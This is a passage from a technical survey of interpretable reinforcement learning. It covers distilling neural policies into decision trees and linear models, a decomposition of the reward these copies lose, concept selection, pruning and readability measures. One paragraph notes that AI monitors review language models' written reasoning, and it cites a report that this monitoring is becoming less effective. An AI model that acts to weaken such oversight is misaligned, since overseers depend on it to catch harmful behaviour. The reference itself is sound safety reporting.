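The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies D² by 495,000. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, yet a D of 0.015 allows a loss of 111. The bound is useful as a guide to training, because it shows that a copy should choose actions with a high advantage and keep its probabilities close to the network's. Dispoto and colleagues train a linear copy on both goals using a fixed set of recorded play, whereas VIPER has to keep consulting the network. They report that their method can outperform plain imitation, particularly in trading.

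How much return a copy keeps depends heavily on the task and the type of copy. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied networks trained by several standard algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) into three kinds of simple model. The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the original network's:

| Task and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
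| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those agents took the same action at every step, which any model can copy.

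Both regressions are linear, but they choose actions differently. Logistic regression computes a separate score for each action and picks the highest. The linear regression here predicts the action's number and rounds it, which treats the numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, the left engine is action 1, the main engine is 2 and the right engine is 3, so a prediction between left and right may fire the main engine. The linear regression's failure is therefore weak evidence against linear copies in general.

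The Atari results look excellent, but those copies are barely readable because their inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A person can follow a test such as "is feature 13 at most 0.81?" without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities such as speed and tilt, so people can read the copies, but the trees lost between 18% and 54% of the return.

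The last row also shows that the copy with higher fidelity can earn the lower return. The tree agreed with the DQN network in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned less than half the network's return, while logistic regression earned almost double it. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure, which is reasonable if the copy will replace the network. If the network stays in control, a copy that plays twice as well is a bad explanation, because it leaves out whatever the network does wrong.

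Language models trained with reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people another kind of readable layer. Developers typically have a second AI system review this text and the model's actions to catch harmful behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, based on tests of models before release. Written reasoning may therefore become less useful for oversight.

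## Where a readable policy loses reward

When Qian and colleagues copied LunarLander networks into decision trees, the trees lost between 18% and 54% of the return. We can't tell the cause from the size of the loss alone. The inputs might lack something the task needs, a small tree might be unable to combine them well enough, or the training method might have missed a good small tree. It helps to separate these causes because each calls for a different remedy.

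Take four policies for the same task and compare their expected returns, averaged over the possible starting states:

- V_best is the return of the best possible policy, which can use the whole state.
- V_concepts is the return of the best concept policy, with no restriction on the action selector f.
- V_simple is the return of the best concept policy whose f is simple, for example a tree with at most eight leaves (the endings where it picks an action).
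- V_trained is the return of the readable policy that training actually produced.

The total gap is then

V_best − V_trained = (V_best − V_concepts) + (V_concepts − V_simple) + (V_simple − V_trained)

We call these three differences the omission loss, the simplicity loss and the search loss. The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. None of the losses can be negative, because every simple concept policy is also a concept policy, and every concept policy is one of the possible policies. Mistakes by the concept predictor g count as omission loss, because f cannot use information that g gets wrong. The simplicity loss depends on how large a tree people are willing to read. It would be zero with no limit on size, because a tree with one leaf for every combination of concept values can represent any f.

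Researchers rarely know V_best, so they compare a readable policy with a trained neural network, which has a search loss of its own. Because of that loss, Zabounidis and colleagues' concept policies could beat a standard network at tag.

### What the concepts leave out

It isn't always obvious which loss a missing concept causes. Delfosse and colleagues mention that their lists of objects do not yet cover mazes, such as those in the Atari game MsPacman. If a maze never changed, f could learn which positions have a wall beside them, and the difficulty would be the length of that rule. If the maze changes, no f can work out the walls from the positions of the ghosts and pellets, so the loss is one of omission.

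Raman and colleagues measure what a set of concepts omits by its abstraction error, ε. This is the largest difference in action values between two states that the concepts fail to tell apart:

ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a and all pairs of states with g(s) = g(s′)

Here Q is the action value under the best possible policy. To turn ε into a limit on lost reward, they use a result about merging similar states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove that

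V_best − V_concepts ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof considers a simplified task in which states with the same description become one state, with averaged rewards and transitions:

1. Within a group, action values differ by at most ε, so using an average for the whole group adds an error of at most ε. The error can recur at every later step, with discounting, so the action values in the simplified task are wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).
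2. A poor action may look too good by that amount, while the best action looks too bad by the same amount. Choosing the poor action therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent might make a choice this bad at every step. The discounted total is 2ε/(1 − γ)².

Raman and colleagues illustrate the importance of choosing the right concept with four states arranged in a loop. The agent can stay where it is or move to either neighbour. It earns 1 for each step that it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing in states 2 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the best policy stays in an odd state forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and moves out of an even state at once, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action values are:

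| State | Value of staying | Value of moving, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the agent may have only one concept. If the concept is "the state's number is even", it groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The states in each group have identical action values, so ε is 0 and the bound correctly implies no loss. The agent stays on odd numbers, moves on even ones, and averages 9.5 over the four starting states.

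If the concept is "the number is divisible by 3", the agent can recognise state 3 but must treat 1, 2 and 4 alike. Its best policy is to stay in state 3 and move right everywhere else. From state 2 it reaches state 3 in one step, so it still gets 9. From state 1 it has to pass through state 2, so it gets 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of 10. From state 4 it gets 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 instead of 9. The average is about 9.07.

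The largest loss from any state is therefore 0.9. Staying has a value of 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the abstraction error is 1.9 and the bound is 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380. No policy in this task can earn more than 10, so a bound of 380 on the loss is useless.

One reason for the mismatch is that ε measures differences in action values even when they don't change which action is best. In a corridor with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end, walking right is best everywhere, so an agent with no concepts can act perfectly. But with γ = 0.9, walking right is worth 1 from the last square before the end and only 0.39 from ten steps away. Treating these squares alike gives an ε of at least 0.61 and a bound of more than 120, although the omission loss is zero.

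Abel and colleagues point out that their bound is meaningless once it reaches the largest possible return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that return is 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, the value SCoBots use. Few short lists of concepts for a video game are likely to meet that condition. In Pong, for example, the concepts would have to distinguish states where the paddle will just reach the ball from states where it will just miss, because their values are very different.

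Their experiments help show what happens when the condition fails. They solved several small tasks exactly, merged states whose action values differed by no more than ε, and raised ε step by step. In a grid where moving up is always best, all the states in a row have the same action values, so 40 states could be merged into 10 without losing reward. In a randomly generated task with 100 states, reward fell gradually as more states merged. In Taxi, where the agent collects passengers and delivers them, reward held steady and then dropped sharply once ε passed about 0.025. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to Taxi having a goal. An agent that lacks some crucial piece of information never completes the task and earns nothing, whereas the random task has many policies that are nearly as good as the best.

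In many tasks in interpretable reinforcement learning, as in Taxi, omitting a single concept can eliminate nearly all the reward. For example, an agent that can't tell whether it is carrying the key may never open the door.

### An algorithm for choosing the concepts

Although the bound guarantees little, the idea behind it is useful for choosing concepts. A concept matters if, without it, the agent would confuse states with different action values. Raman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). People supply a long list of candidate yes-or-no concepts and a limit k on how many the agent may use. The algorithm then works as follows:

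1. Train an ordinary neural policy and a second network that estimates its action values.
2. Run the policy for 200,000 steps and record the states it visits, along with the values of all the candidate concepts.
3. For each pair of states, compute the largest difference in the value of any action.
4. Choose the k concepts for which these differences, added up over all the pairs the concepts fail to separate, are smallest. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy takes different actions, or somewhat fewer if no choice achieves that.
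5. Train g to predict the chosen concepts, then train f by reinforcement learning.

In the four-state loop, the "even" concept doesn't separate the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), which both have a difference of 0. "Divisible by 3" doesn't separate (1, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 4), whose differences of 1.9, 1.9 and 0 add up to 3.8, so DRS picks "even".

Raman and colleagues prove that one version of this algorithm finds the k concepts with the smallest possible ε. That version has no 75% rule, and it counts a pair as separated only if the concepts also separate every pair with a larger difference. The researchers dropped this ordering requirement in their experiments because it was too strict and lowered the reward in CartPole. The proof therefore doesn't cover the version they tested, which minimises a total instead of the worst case.

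They compared DRS with three simpler ways of choosing a quarter of the candidates: picking at random, favoring concepts that were true about half the time, and favoring concepts that individually explained the most variation in action values. When g was perfect, DRS did best in four of five tasks, beating the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 28% in a key-and-door grid world, 5% in Boxing and 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. It did poorly in Pong. When g was a trained network that made mistakes, DRS was the best or close to the best in all four tasks they tried, including Pong. They suggest that its Pong concepts cope better with uncertainty, but this looks like a guess.

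In the grid world, DRS consistently kept concepts for the direction the agent faces, while the second and third alternatives left them out. Direction affects which action is best, because an agent facing away from the door has to turn before it walks. This is good evidence that DRS selects concepts as intended, because they affect which action is best.

It is less clear that DRS can replace a person's judgement. The only comparison with a hand-picked list used the bird photographs from image classification, for which earlier researchers had chosen 112 of 312 attributes. DRS selected the same 112, but so did the method that prefers attributes present about half the time.

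The experiments also show how the number and accuracy of concepts limit reward. Out of a maximum of 100, CartPole agents with two concepts scored at most 38, and those whose concept predictors were 85% accurate scored at most 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score was 77. In the grid world, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93, but it was not enough for good performance in Pong or the insulin task.

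Ten percentage points of accuracy matter so much partly because separating two states by a concept depends on two predictions. If the concept truly differs between the states and each prediction is independently correct with probability p, the predictions differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 90.5% for p = 0.95 and 74.5% for p = 0.85. If the errors are not independent, the separation can be much worse. Raman and colleagues prove that even when every concept is almost always predicted correctly, a few errors in the wrong states can make the two most different states in the task look identical. High average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that g works in the states that matter most.

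The CartPole score of 77 also shows why it is worth separating the three losses. With three yes-or-no concepts, any f fits in a table of eight rows, so the need for a readable f is unlikely to explain the missing 23 points. Marton and colleagues' trees, which are also readable, earned the maximum of 500 in this task. Those trees received the cart's position, the pole's angle and both speeds as numbers and learned their own thresholds. The concepts for DRS used thresholds that people set in advance, two each for position and angle and four each for the speeds. Much of the shortfall probably comes from those coarse concepts and from errors in g.

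### What a simple rule can't express

A decision tree can require too many tests even when its concepts contain all the information the agent needs. Suppose a Pong agent receives the heights of the ball and the paddle, each a whole number from 1 to N, and has to decide whether the ball is above the paddle. The tree can test only one height at a time, with questions such as "is the ball's height more than 50?"

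An exact tree needs at least 2N − 1 leaves. The two heights are equal in N states, where the answer is "no", and each of these states needs its own leaf. If one leaf handled both (3, 3) and (7, 7), with the ball's height first, it would also handle (7, 3), because each test restricts only one height. The ball is above the paddle in that state, so the leaf would give the wrong answer. By the same argument, each of the N − 1 states in which the ball is exactly one step higher needs its own leaf, and these leaves must be separate from the first N because their answer is "yes".

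A decision tree that tests two heights separately needs 419 leaves to compare them across the 210 rows of pixels on an Atari screen. If the agent instead receives the difference between the heights as a concept, the tree needs one test ("is the difference above 0?") and two leaves.

An agent doesn't have to be exact. If mistakes are acceptable when the ball's and paddle's heights differ by less than 8 pixels, a tree that approximates the comparison in steps up the screen needs only about 27 leaves. This is closer to how trees work in practice, and it explains why a distilled Pong tree can play well without relational concepts. But 27 leaves are still a clumsy way to write "the ball is above the paddle", and a reader might not recognise the rule.

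Another example is parity, or whether an odd number of k yes-or-no concepts are true. A lamp with several switches works this way if flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on. Changing any one concept changes the answer, so a decision tree must test all k of them and needs 2ᵏ leaves. With ten concepts, that is 1,024 leaves, while a neural network needs only ten hidden units because it can count the true concepts and then respond to the total.

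People can state the parity rule in a sentence, so this failure is a limitation of trees, not of readable policies in general. A short program that counts would also work, as would a tree with the concept "an odd number of switches are on". Parity is an extreme case that few control tasks resemble, but almost every game involves comparisons between two objects.

SCoBots normally receive relational concepts such as distances and speeds. Delfosse and colleagues tested how much these relations matter by removing them and leaving only the properties of single objects, such as current and previous positions. The trees did worse in six of nine Atari games, while the neural networks did clearly worse only in Seaquest.

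In eight games, the networks played about as well without relations as with them, so the positions must have contained nearly all the information those networks were using. The trees' losses in those games therefore can't be mainly due to missing information. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a network can recompute the relations internally. For example, a single unit with a weight of +1 on the ball's height and −1 on the paddle's computes the difference between the two. The researchers add that a tree can't do this, which is slightly too strong, since a big enough tree can approximate any comparison.

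It is harder to say how much of the lost reward is simplicity loss, because VIPER made the trees by copying the networks, and a better method might have found better trees of the same size. The count of six games is also approximate, because each agent had only three training runs.

### Why every network has an equivalent tree, but rarely a small one

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that a decision tree can reproduce any neural network exactly. Delfosse and colleagues cite this result when they explain why SCoBots replace a network with a tree. The result may seem to imply that a readable policy need not lose reward.

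The result is easiest to follow for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have positive sums, the rest of the network only involves addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so its output is a single weighted sum of the original inputs. A tree can check whether each unit's sum is positive, in order, and put the right weighted sum at each leaf.

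The problem is the number of leaves, since n hidden units can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns of answers. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer alone could produce 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and calls that "already intractable". SCoBots train networks with two layers of 64 units, so the limit is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Many of the patterns are impossible, and removing them can make the tree for a small network much smaller. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x², and its tree initially had 16 leaves. Some of the tests were redundant. For example, any number below −1.16 is also below 0.32, so a branch for numbers below −1.16 doesn't need to test against 0.32. Removing such tests left five leaves. The shorter tree's boundaries were not symmetrical around zero, which showed that the network had not learned that x and −x have the same square.

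In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to control. Their algorithm builds the tree from the top and, before adding a branch, checks whether any input could reach it. They prove that this check makes the tree grow much more slowly as the network gets wider. For d inputs, each hidden layer of w units multiplies the tree's maximum size by roughly wᵈ/d!, and the final choice between actions multiplies it again.

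MountainCar has two inputs, so a layer of 64 units multiplies the upper limit on the tree's size by about 2,000, and two such layers multiply it by about 4 million. CartPole has four inputs, which raises those factors to about 700,000 and 490 billion. The real trees were small enough for Chang and colleagues to build each one in under a minute, though mostly from much narrower networks. But their CartPole trees still grew faster than their MountainCar trees, and a game with dozens of concepts has far more inputs than either.

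Besides their size, these trees are hard to read because their tests are oblique and can combine every input. Chang and colleagues use their trees for verification rather than reading, keeping the network in control and giving the tree to a program that checks whether the controller will always reach its goal. This made checking up to 21 times faster in MountainCar and twice as fast in CartPole. For a MountainCar network with one hidden unit, whose tree had three leaves, the program could check 38 steps ahead within about 17 hours using the network and 64 steps ahead using the tree.

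The equivalence therefore applies to trees that can grow to any size and test combinations of inputs. It gives no reason to expect a 20-leaf tree that tests one concept at a time to match a network. SCoBots don't use the exact conversion; they use VIPER, whose trees only approximate the network.

### When training misses the best simple policy

Measuring the search loss requires knowing how much reward the best simple policy gets. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* makes this possible for small tasks with a method called OMDT, which needs a complete description of the task, including the probability of every transition. OMDT sets up one large optimisation problem whose unknowns are the tree's tests, thresholds and leaf actions, and how often the agent would take each action in each state. The constraints are that the agent must leave each state as often as it enters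 it, after allowing for discounting and starting states, and that every state that ends at the same leaf must get the same action. A general-purpose solver then finds better and better trees until it can prove that no tree of the chosen size gets more reward.

The experiments limited trees to three tests in a row, which allows at most eight leaves, and compared OMDT with VIPER. The trees received the state itself, so there was no omission loss. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the return of the best possible policy. For these five tasks, the solver proved that its trees were optimal:

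| Task | Best small tree | VIPER's small tree | Simplicity loss | VIPER's search loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (match a pattern) | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| FrozenLake, 4×4 grid | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| FrozenLake, 8×8 grid | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Traffic lights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the smallest FrozenLake grid, VIPER's readable decision tree loses a third of the achievable reward. Nearly all of that loss comes from the training method, since a better tree of the same size exists.

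The XOR task is parity with two concepts, so a decision tree with four leaves can represent the expert's policy exactly. VIPER fails there because it picks one test at a time, and neither test is useful until the tree has split on the other.

In FrozenLake, copying an expert can itself lose reward. The agent has to cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into holes, and it often slips sideways. In the 12×12 version, the best possible policy often passes through the right-hand side of the map, and VIPER's small tree used some of its leaves to copy what the expert does there. But the tree couldn't reproduce the whole policy, and the agent it controlled never reached that side. The tree had too few leaves left for the part the agent did cross, so the agent walked into holes. OMDT used its leaves for places its own agent would visit. Its tree scored 0.68, compared with 0.19 for VIPER's.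 The solver ran out of time before proving that 0.68 was the best possible score, so VIPER's search loss was at least 0.49.

The expert's action values don't solve this problem, because they measure the return when the expert acts from the next step on. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. A narrow path between holes leads there in 10 steps, and a path along the wall takes 20. At the fork, the expert values the narrow path at 0.90 and the wall path at 0.82, so it chooses the narrow one. A small tree may express "follow the wall" but not every turn of the narrow path. If the tree copies the expert at the fork and then falls into a hole, its return is 0, whereas following the wall would have given it 0.82.

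The theoretical guarantee for this kind of copying assumes that the student can represent the expert's policy, which a limit on size rules out. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the best readable policy and the behaviour of the best unrestricted one. The two may look quite different. In a task where a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid, a tree that copied the best policy exactly had 68 tests, while OMDT found a tree with 7 that earned the same return.

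Copying can fail, but searching directly for the best tree is also difficult. The problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every task. There are about 10¹⁴ possible trees of this size for the robot task and about 10³⁰ for a task in which a company decides how much stock to order. Noughts and crosses against a random opponent has 2,424 states, and the best tree OMDT found in two hours scored 0.43, while VIPER reached 0.80 in 21 seconds.

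SPOT is meant to make direct search faster. It starts with a tree and calculates how valuable each state is, and how often the agent visits it, when that tree is in control. It then looks for the tree that would choose the best next actions if those values stayed fixed, and repeats the process with the new tree. With the values fixed, the solver can work out each state's contribution separately. It has to search only over the parts of the tree, and several processors can share the work. Xiong and colleagues report that this is about ten times faster than existing approaches. However, the guarantee is weaker, because each round finds the best tree for that round and not necessarily for the whole task.

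Both methods need a full model of a task with a limited number of states, so researchers can't use either to find out how well the best small tree would play an Atari game. When an Atari tree does badly, they usually can't tell whether any tree that small would do badly or the search missed a better one.

Adding concepts can occasionally lower a readable policy's reward. In Grandien and colleagues' Pong experiment, readable rules did much worse with the full list of concepts than with a shortened one. Extra concepts can't make the best simple policy worse, because rules don't have to include them. The whole drop must therefore be search loss, meaning that the search failed to find better rules that were still available.

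### Moving the complexity into the concepts

The best remedy for a simplicity loss is often a better concept, such as the difference between two heights or "an odd number of switches are on". This moves complexity from f into g, where people can name the concept and, if it is a formula, check it once.

Adding relations between objects gives people more concepts to understand. Ten objects form 45 pairs, so even one relation per pair adds 45 concepts, and SCoBots have formulas for several relations. Delfosse and colleagues warn that irrelevant concepts make training harder and the resulting tree harder to inspect, so they let people remove concepts by hand. For example, people can remove object colours in Pong, where they are useless. Colour is essential in MsPacman because it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

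DRS automates this kind of pruning, but it selects concepts only by whether they separate the right states, regardless of how complex f is. If two lists of equal length separate states equally well, DRS does not favor the one that would allow a smaller tree. An algorithm for choosing concepts for readable policies would also have to account for this complexity, which it could do by fitting a small tree to each promising list.

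Concepts should also absorb only some of the complexity. If the only concept were "the paddle should move up", f would be trivial, but the policy would be no more readable than a neural network because g would compute the whole decision. "The ball is above the paddle" is a better concept because a person can check it by looking at the screen, without knowing anything about the policy. Some useful concepts lie between these extremes. One of the SCoBots formulas estimates where a moving object will land, and a single test on that estimate could replace many tests on positions and speeds. But to rely on the estimate, a reader has to know how the formula works and when it fails, for example if the ball bounces off a wall first.

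## How large the trade-off is when it is measured

Measuring the trade-off requires a number for reward and one for readability. Running the policy gives the reward, but readability has no agreed measure, and common measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves takes far longer to read in full than the 36 numbers of a linear policy for LunarLander. But a single decision takes ten comparisons in the tree, while the linear policy needs 32 multiplications, 32 additions and three comparisons.

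The same conflict occurs in real controllers. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distilled a neural controller for a 5G phone network into formulas, and used a rival method to distil it into a tree. The formulas contained 56 variables, constants and operators, while the tree had 532 nodes. But the formulas typically took 95 microseconds per decision and used 18 megabytes of memory, compared with 45 microseconds and 12 megabytes for the tree.

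Computer time is also a poor proxy for human effort, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, while a person takes longer to multiply them. None of these measures depends on whether an input is a height above the ground or an unnamed number from a neural network. User studies would detect such differences, but they are slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on counts and timings.

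### Forty thousand policies written out as code

Kohler and colleagues tried to make the timings fairer. They took neural networks that others had already trained on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems such as CartPole, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They distilled each network into 15 kinds of student: a linear policy, ordinary and oblique trees, each in five sizes (4 to 128 nodes), and neural networks in four small sizes (2×2 to 16×16). Repeated runs with several copying methods, including DAgger and VIPER, produced about 40,000 policies.

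They then rewrote the students as plain Python that performs one small step at a time, which they call unfolding. The linear policy for MountainCar, for example, becomes three weighted sums written out term by term and then two comparisons to find the largest. Without unfolding, the timings mostly reflect the software, because a numerical library can evaluate a whole layer of a network at once. Students of the same kind therefore got almost the same readability score even when their sizes were very different.

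Kohler and colleagues used the time per decision as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by time, but when measured by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

As a check, the researchers timed a program that proves facts about what a network will do in a given range of states. The proofs became exponentially faster as the networks became more readable by either measure. This supports using the measures to compare networks with each other, but not to compare a network with a tree, because proofs about trees need different software.

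For each task, the researchers picked the highest-reward policy of each kind and ran it for another 100 episodes, so that a lucky first score wouldn't count. On LunarLander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network had the best combination of readability and reward. In Pong, a tree had the best combination, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Some fairly readable policies also passed the reward threshold for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

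In Seaquest, no student reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving the game. This is limited evidence against readable policies because all the students, including the neural networks, were small and received 180 numbers that list the objects one by one. SCoBots, which add relations between objects, scored 2,411 with human guidance, though in a somewhat different version of the game. The Atari results also come from only about 400 of the 40,000 policies, compared with 35,000 for classic control, and the agents got their object data from the game.

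To see which tasks suit readable policies, Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the readability scores from facts about each task. The number of values in the state was the best predictor, accounting for 81% of the model's total importance score for decision time and 36% for code size.

Part of this result is arithmetic. A linear policy needs a weight for each pair of input and action, which means 32 weights in LunarLander, 120 in Pong and 3,240 in Seaquest. Sixteen tasks are also few for this kind of analysis. Still, the result fits the argument for better concepts, because replacing 180 raw numbers with a dozen useful ones reduces the number of inputs, the best predictor of readability.

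### Larger trees, then smaller ones

A tree with 128 nodes may be too small to control a walking robot. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed up to 1,024 leaves before trying to shrink the trees. These are the scores before pruning, with their spread:

| Task | Distilled tree | Neural network it copied |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −86 ± 44 | −84 ± 25 |
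| CartPole | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| MountainCar | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −207 ± 212 | −174 ± 107 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

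The trees earned nearly as much reward as the networks on most of the simple tasks, but only 56% and 46% as much on the two hardest robot tasks. The walker's performance also varied widely between attempts, with a spread of 1,061.

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the robot trees had too few leaves. Bastani and colleagues' results support this, since their half-cheetah tree had nearly five times as many leaves and earned 96% of its network's reward. However, that network scored only 4,189, so it may have been easier to match.

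Whether a loss this large matters depends on the reward researchers require to count a task as solved. Kohler and colleagues set this threshold at 3,000 for the half-cheetah, so a tree can pass while earning little more than half of what a good network earns. For the walker, they set it at 2,000 and Ringer and Tokic set it at 1,500, so the tree's score of 1,815 passes only the second threshold.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees in three ways. One method cuts off everything below a chosen depth. Another stops splitting wherever nearly all the recorded states call for the same action. The third did best on most tasks, and it works by removing the parts of the tree that the agent uses least:

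1. Run the tree and count how often the agent passes through each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that choose the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree. If its reward has dropped too far since the last step, or below a fixed minimum, undo the change and try each half of the batch separately.
4. Repeat until no further removal is acceptable.

In CartPole, this took a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its performance. On most tasks, reward declined gradually as the tree shrank, then fell sharply. The continuous version of LunarLander was less orderly:

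| Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the reward with 3% of the leaves, and it stayed above the 200 points that count as solving the task. It also scored far more than the 116-leaf tree it came from. Scores vary so much between landings that some of these differences are probably luck, and choosing the tree with the best score partly selects for luck. The 32-leaf tree would need to be tested on new landings, like the 100 extra episodes that Kohler and colleagues ran, before its score could be trusted.

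Another weakness of pruning by use is that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, as Ringer and Tokic note. They therefore check the reward after each removal, but this can protect a branch that handles emergencies only if an emergency occurs during the test runs.

### How much reward each addition buys

An ordinary tree needs a separate leaf for every distinct action, so it suits a choice between "left" and "right" better than a continuous control such as a throttle. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts a small formula in each leaf instead. In one of the paper's LunarLander trees, a leaf applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal speed is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. It sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

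They trained these trees directly on reward and varied how many features each formula could use:

| Policy | Leaves | Features per formula | Parameters | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with fixed actions | 32 | 0 | 157 | 192 |
| Tree with formulas | 8 | 1 | 69 | 190 |
| Tree with formulas | 8 | 2 | 101 | 258 |
| Tree with formulas | 8 | 3 | 133 | 276 |
| Tree with formulas | 8 | all 8 | 165 | 301 |
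| Small neural network | – | – | 222 | 289 |
| Large neural network | – | – | 68,610 | 299 |

With one feature per formula, a tree with eight leaves did as well as an ordinary tree with 32. Adding a second feature to each formula raised the tree's reward by 68 points, past the 200 needed for a successful landing. The other six features added only 43 points in total. When Paleja and colleagues kept two features per formula and increased the number of leaves from 2 to 32, reward rose only slightly. On this task, a designer who wants more reward should add a feature or two to each formula before adding leaves to the tree.

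Paleja and colleagues emphasise that their trees have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than standard networks. This ratio is a poor measure of how much reward is lost by making a policy readable, because the table shows that a network with 222 parameters performs nearly as well as one with 68,610, and few people could read either.

The tree's claimed 33% advantage over networks in a driving simulation with several lanes matches a comparison with the average of three networks, one of which scored only 646. The tree scored about 1,280, which is about 3% more than the best network's 1,240.

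These experiments also show how much a tree's score can depend on the copying method. On LunarLander, a 256-leaf tree trained on recorded actions from the large network scored −286, while a 32-leaf tree that copied the same network through DAgger scored 185. All the students in Kohler and colleagues' comparison are copies, as are Ringer and Tokic's trees, which learned from recorded state-action pairs. Their results are therefore a lower bound on the reward readable policies can earn, and better training might raise it.

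In a simulation of Interstate 94 in Michigan, a decision tree with four leaves and two features per formula earned a reward of 911, compared with 897 to 907 for three neural networks. The five trees that Paleja and colleagues tested there earned between 859 and 911. Although these rewards differed by at most 6%, the number of unsafe lane changes over ten drives ranged from none for the best tree to 30 for the worst.

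### The same concepts with three action selectors

Most of these comparisons change the inputs, the training method and the kind of policy all at once. Lu and colleagues come closer to measuring the reward lost solely from using a readable action selector. They tested their controllers on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. In the first task, slicing, the controller divides a cell's radio capacity among three kinds of traffic. In the second, handover, it decides when a phone should switch to another cell.

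Experts named a few concepts for each task, such as signal quality and cell load, and small learned encoders computed each concept's value from the network's measurements. For handover, the distilled policy was a short list of rules. Under the first rule, the phone switches to the new cell if that cell's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47. For slicing, the policy was one formula for each kind of traffic.

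The researchers then swapped the action selector and kept the concepts. Reward is a fraction of the original network's, and "symbols" counts the basic parts of each selector:

| Action selector | Slicing reward | Slicing symbols | Handover reward | Handover symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.743 | 34 | 0.794 | 30 |
| Formulas or rules | 0.782 | 56 | 0.871 | 26 |
| Neural network | 0.868 | 3,217 | 0.868 | 2,105 |

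In slicing, the formulas earned about 10% less reward than a neural selector with the same concepts, while in handover the rules earned no less than the neural selector. Both neural selectors earned 13% less than the original network. That part of the loss must come from the concepts or the copying, so a more complicated selector of this kind would not recover it.

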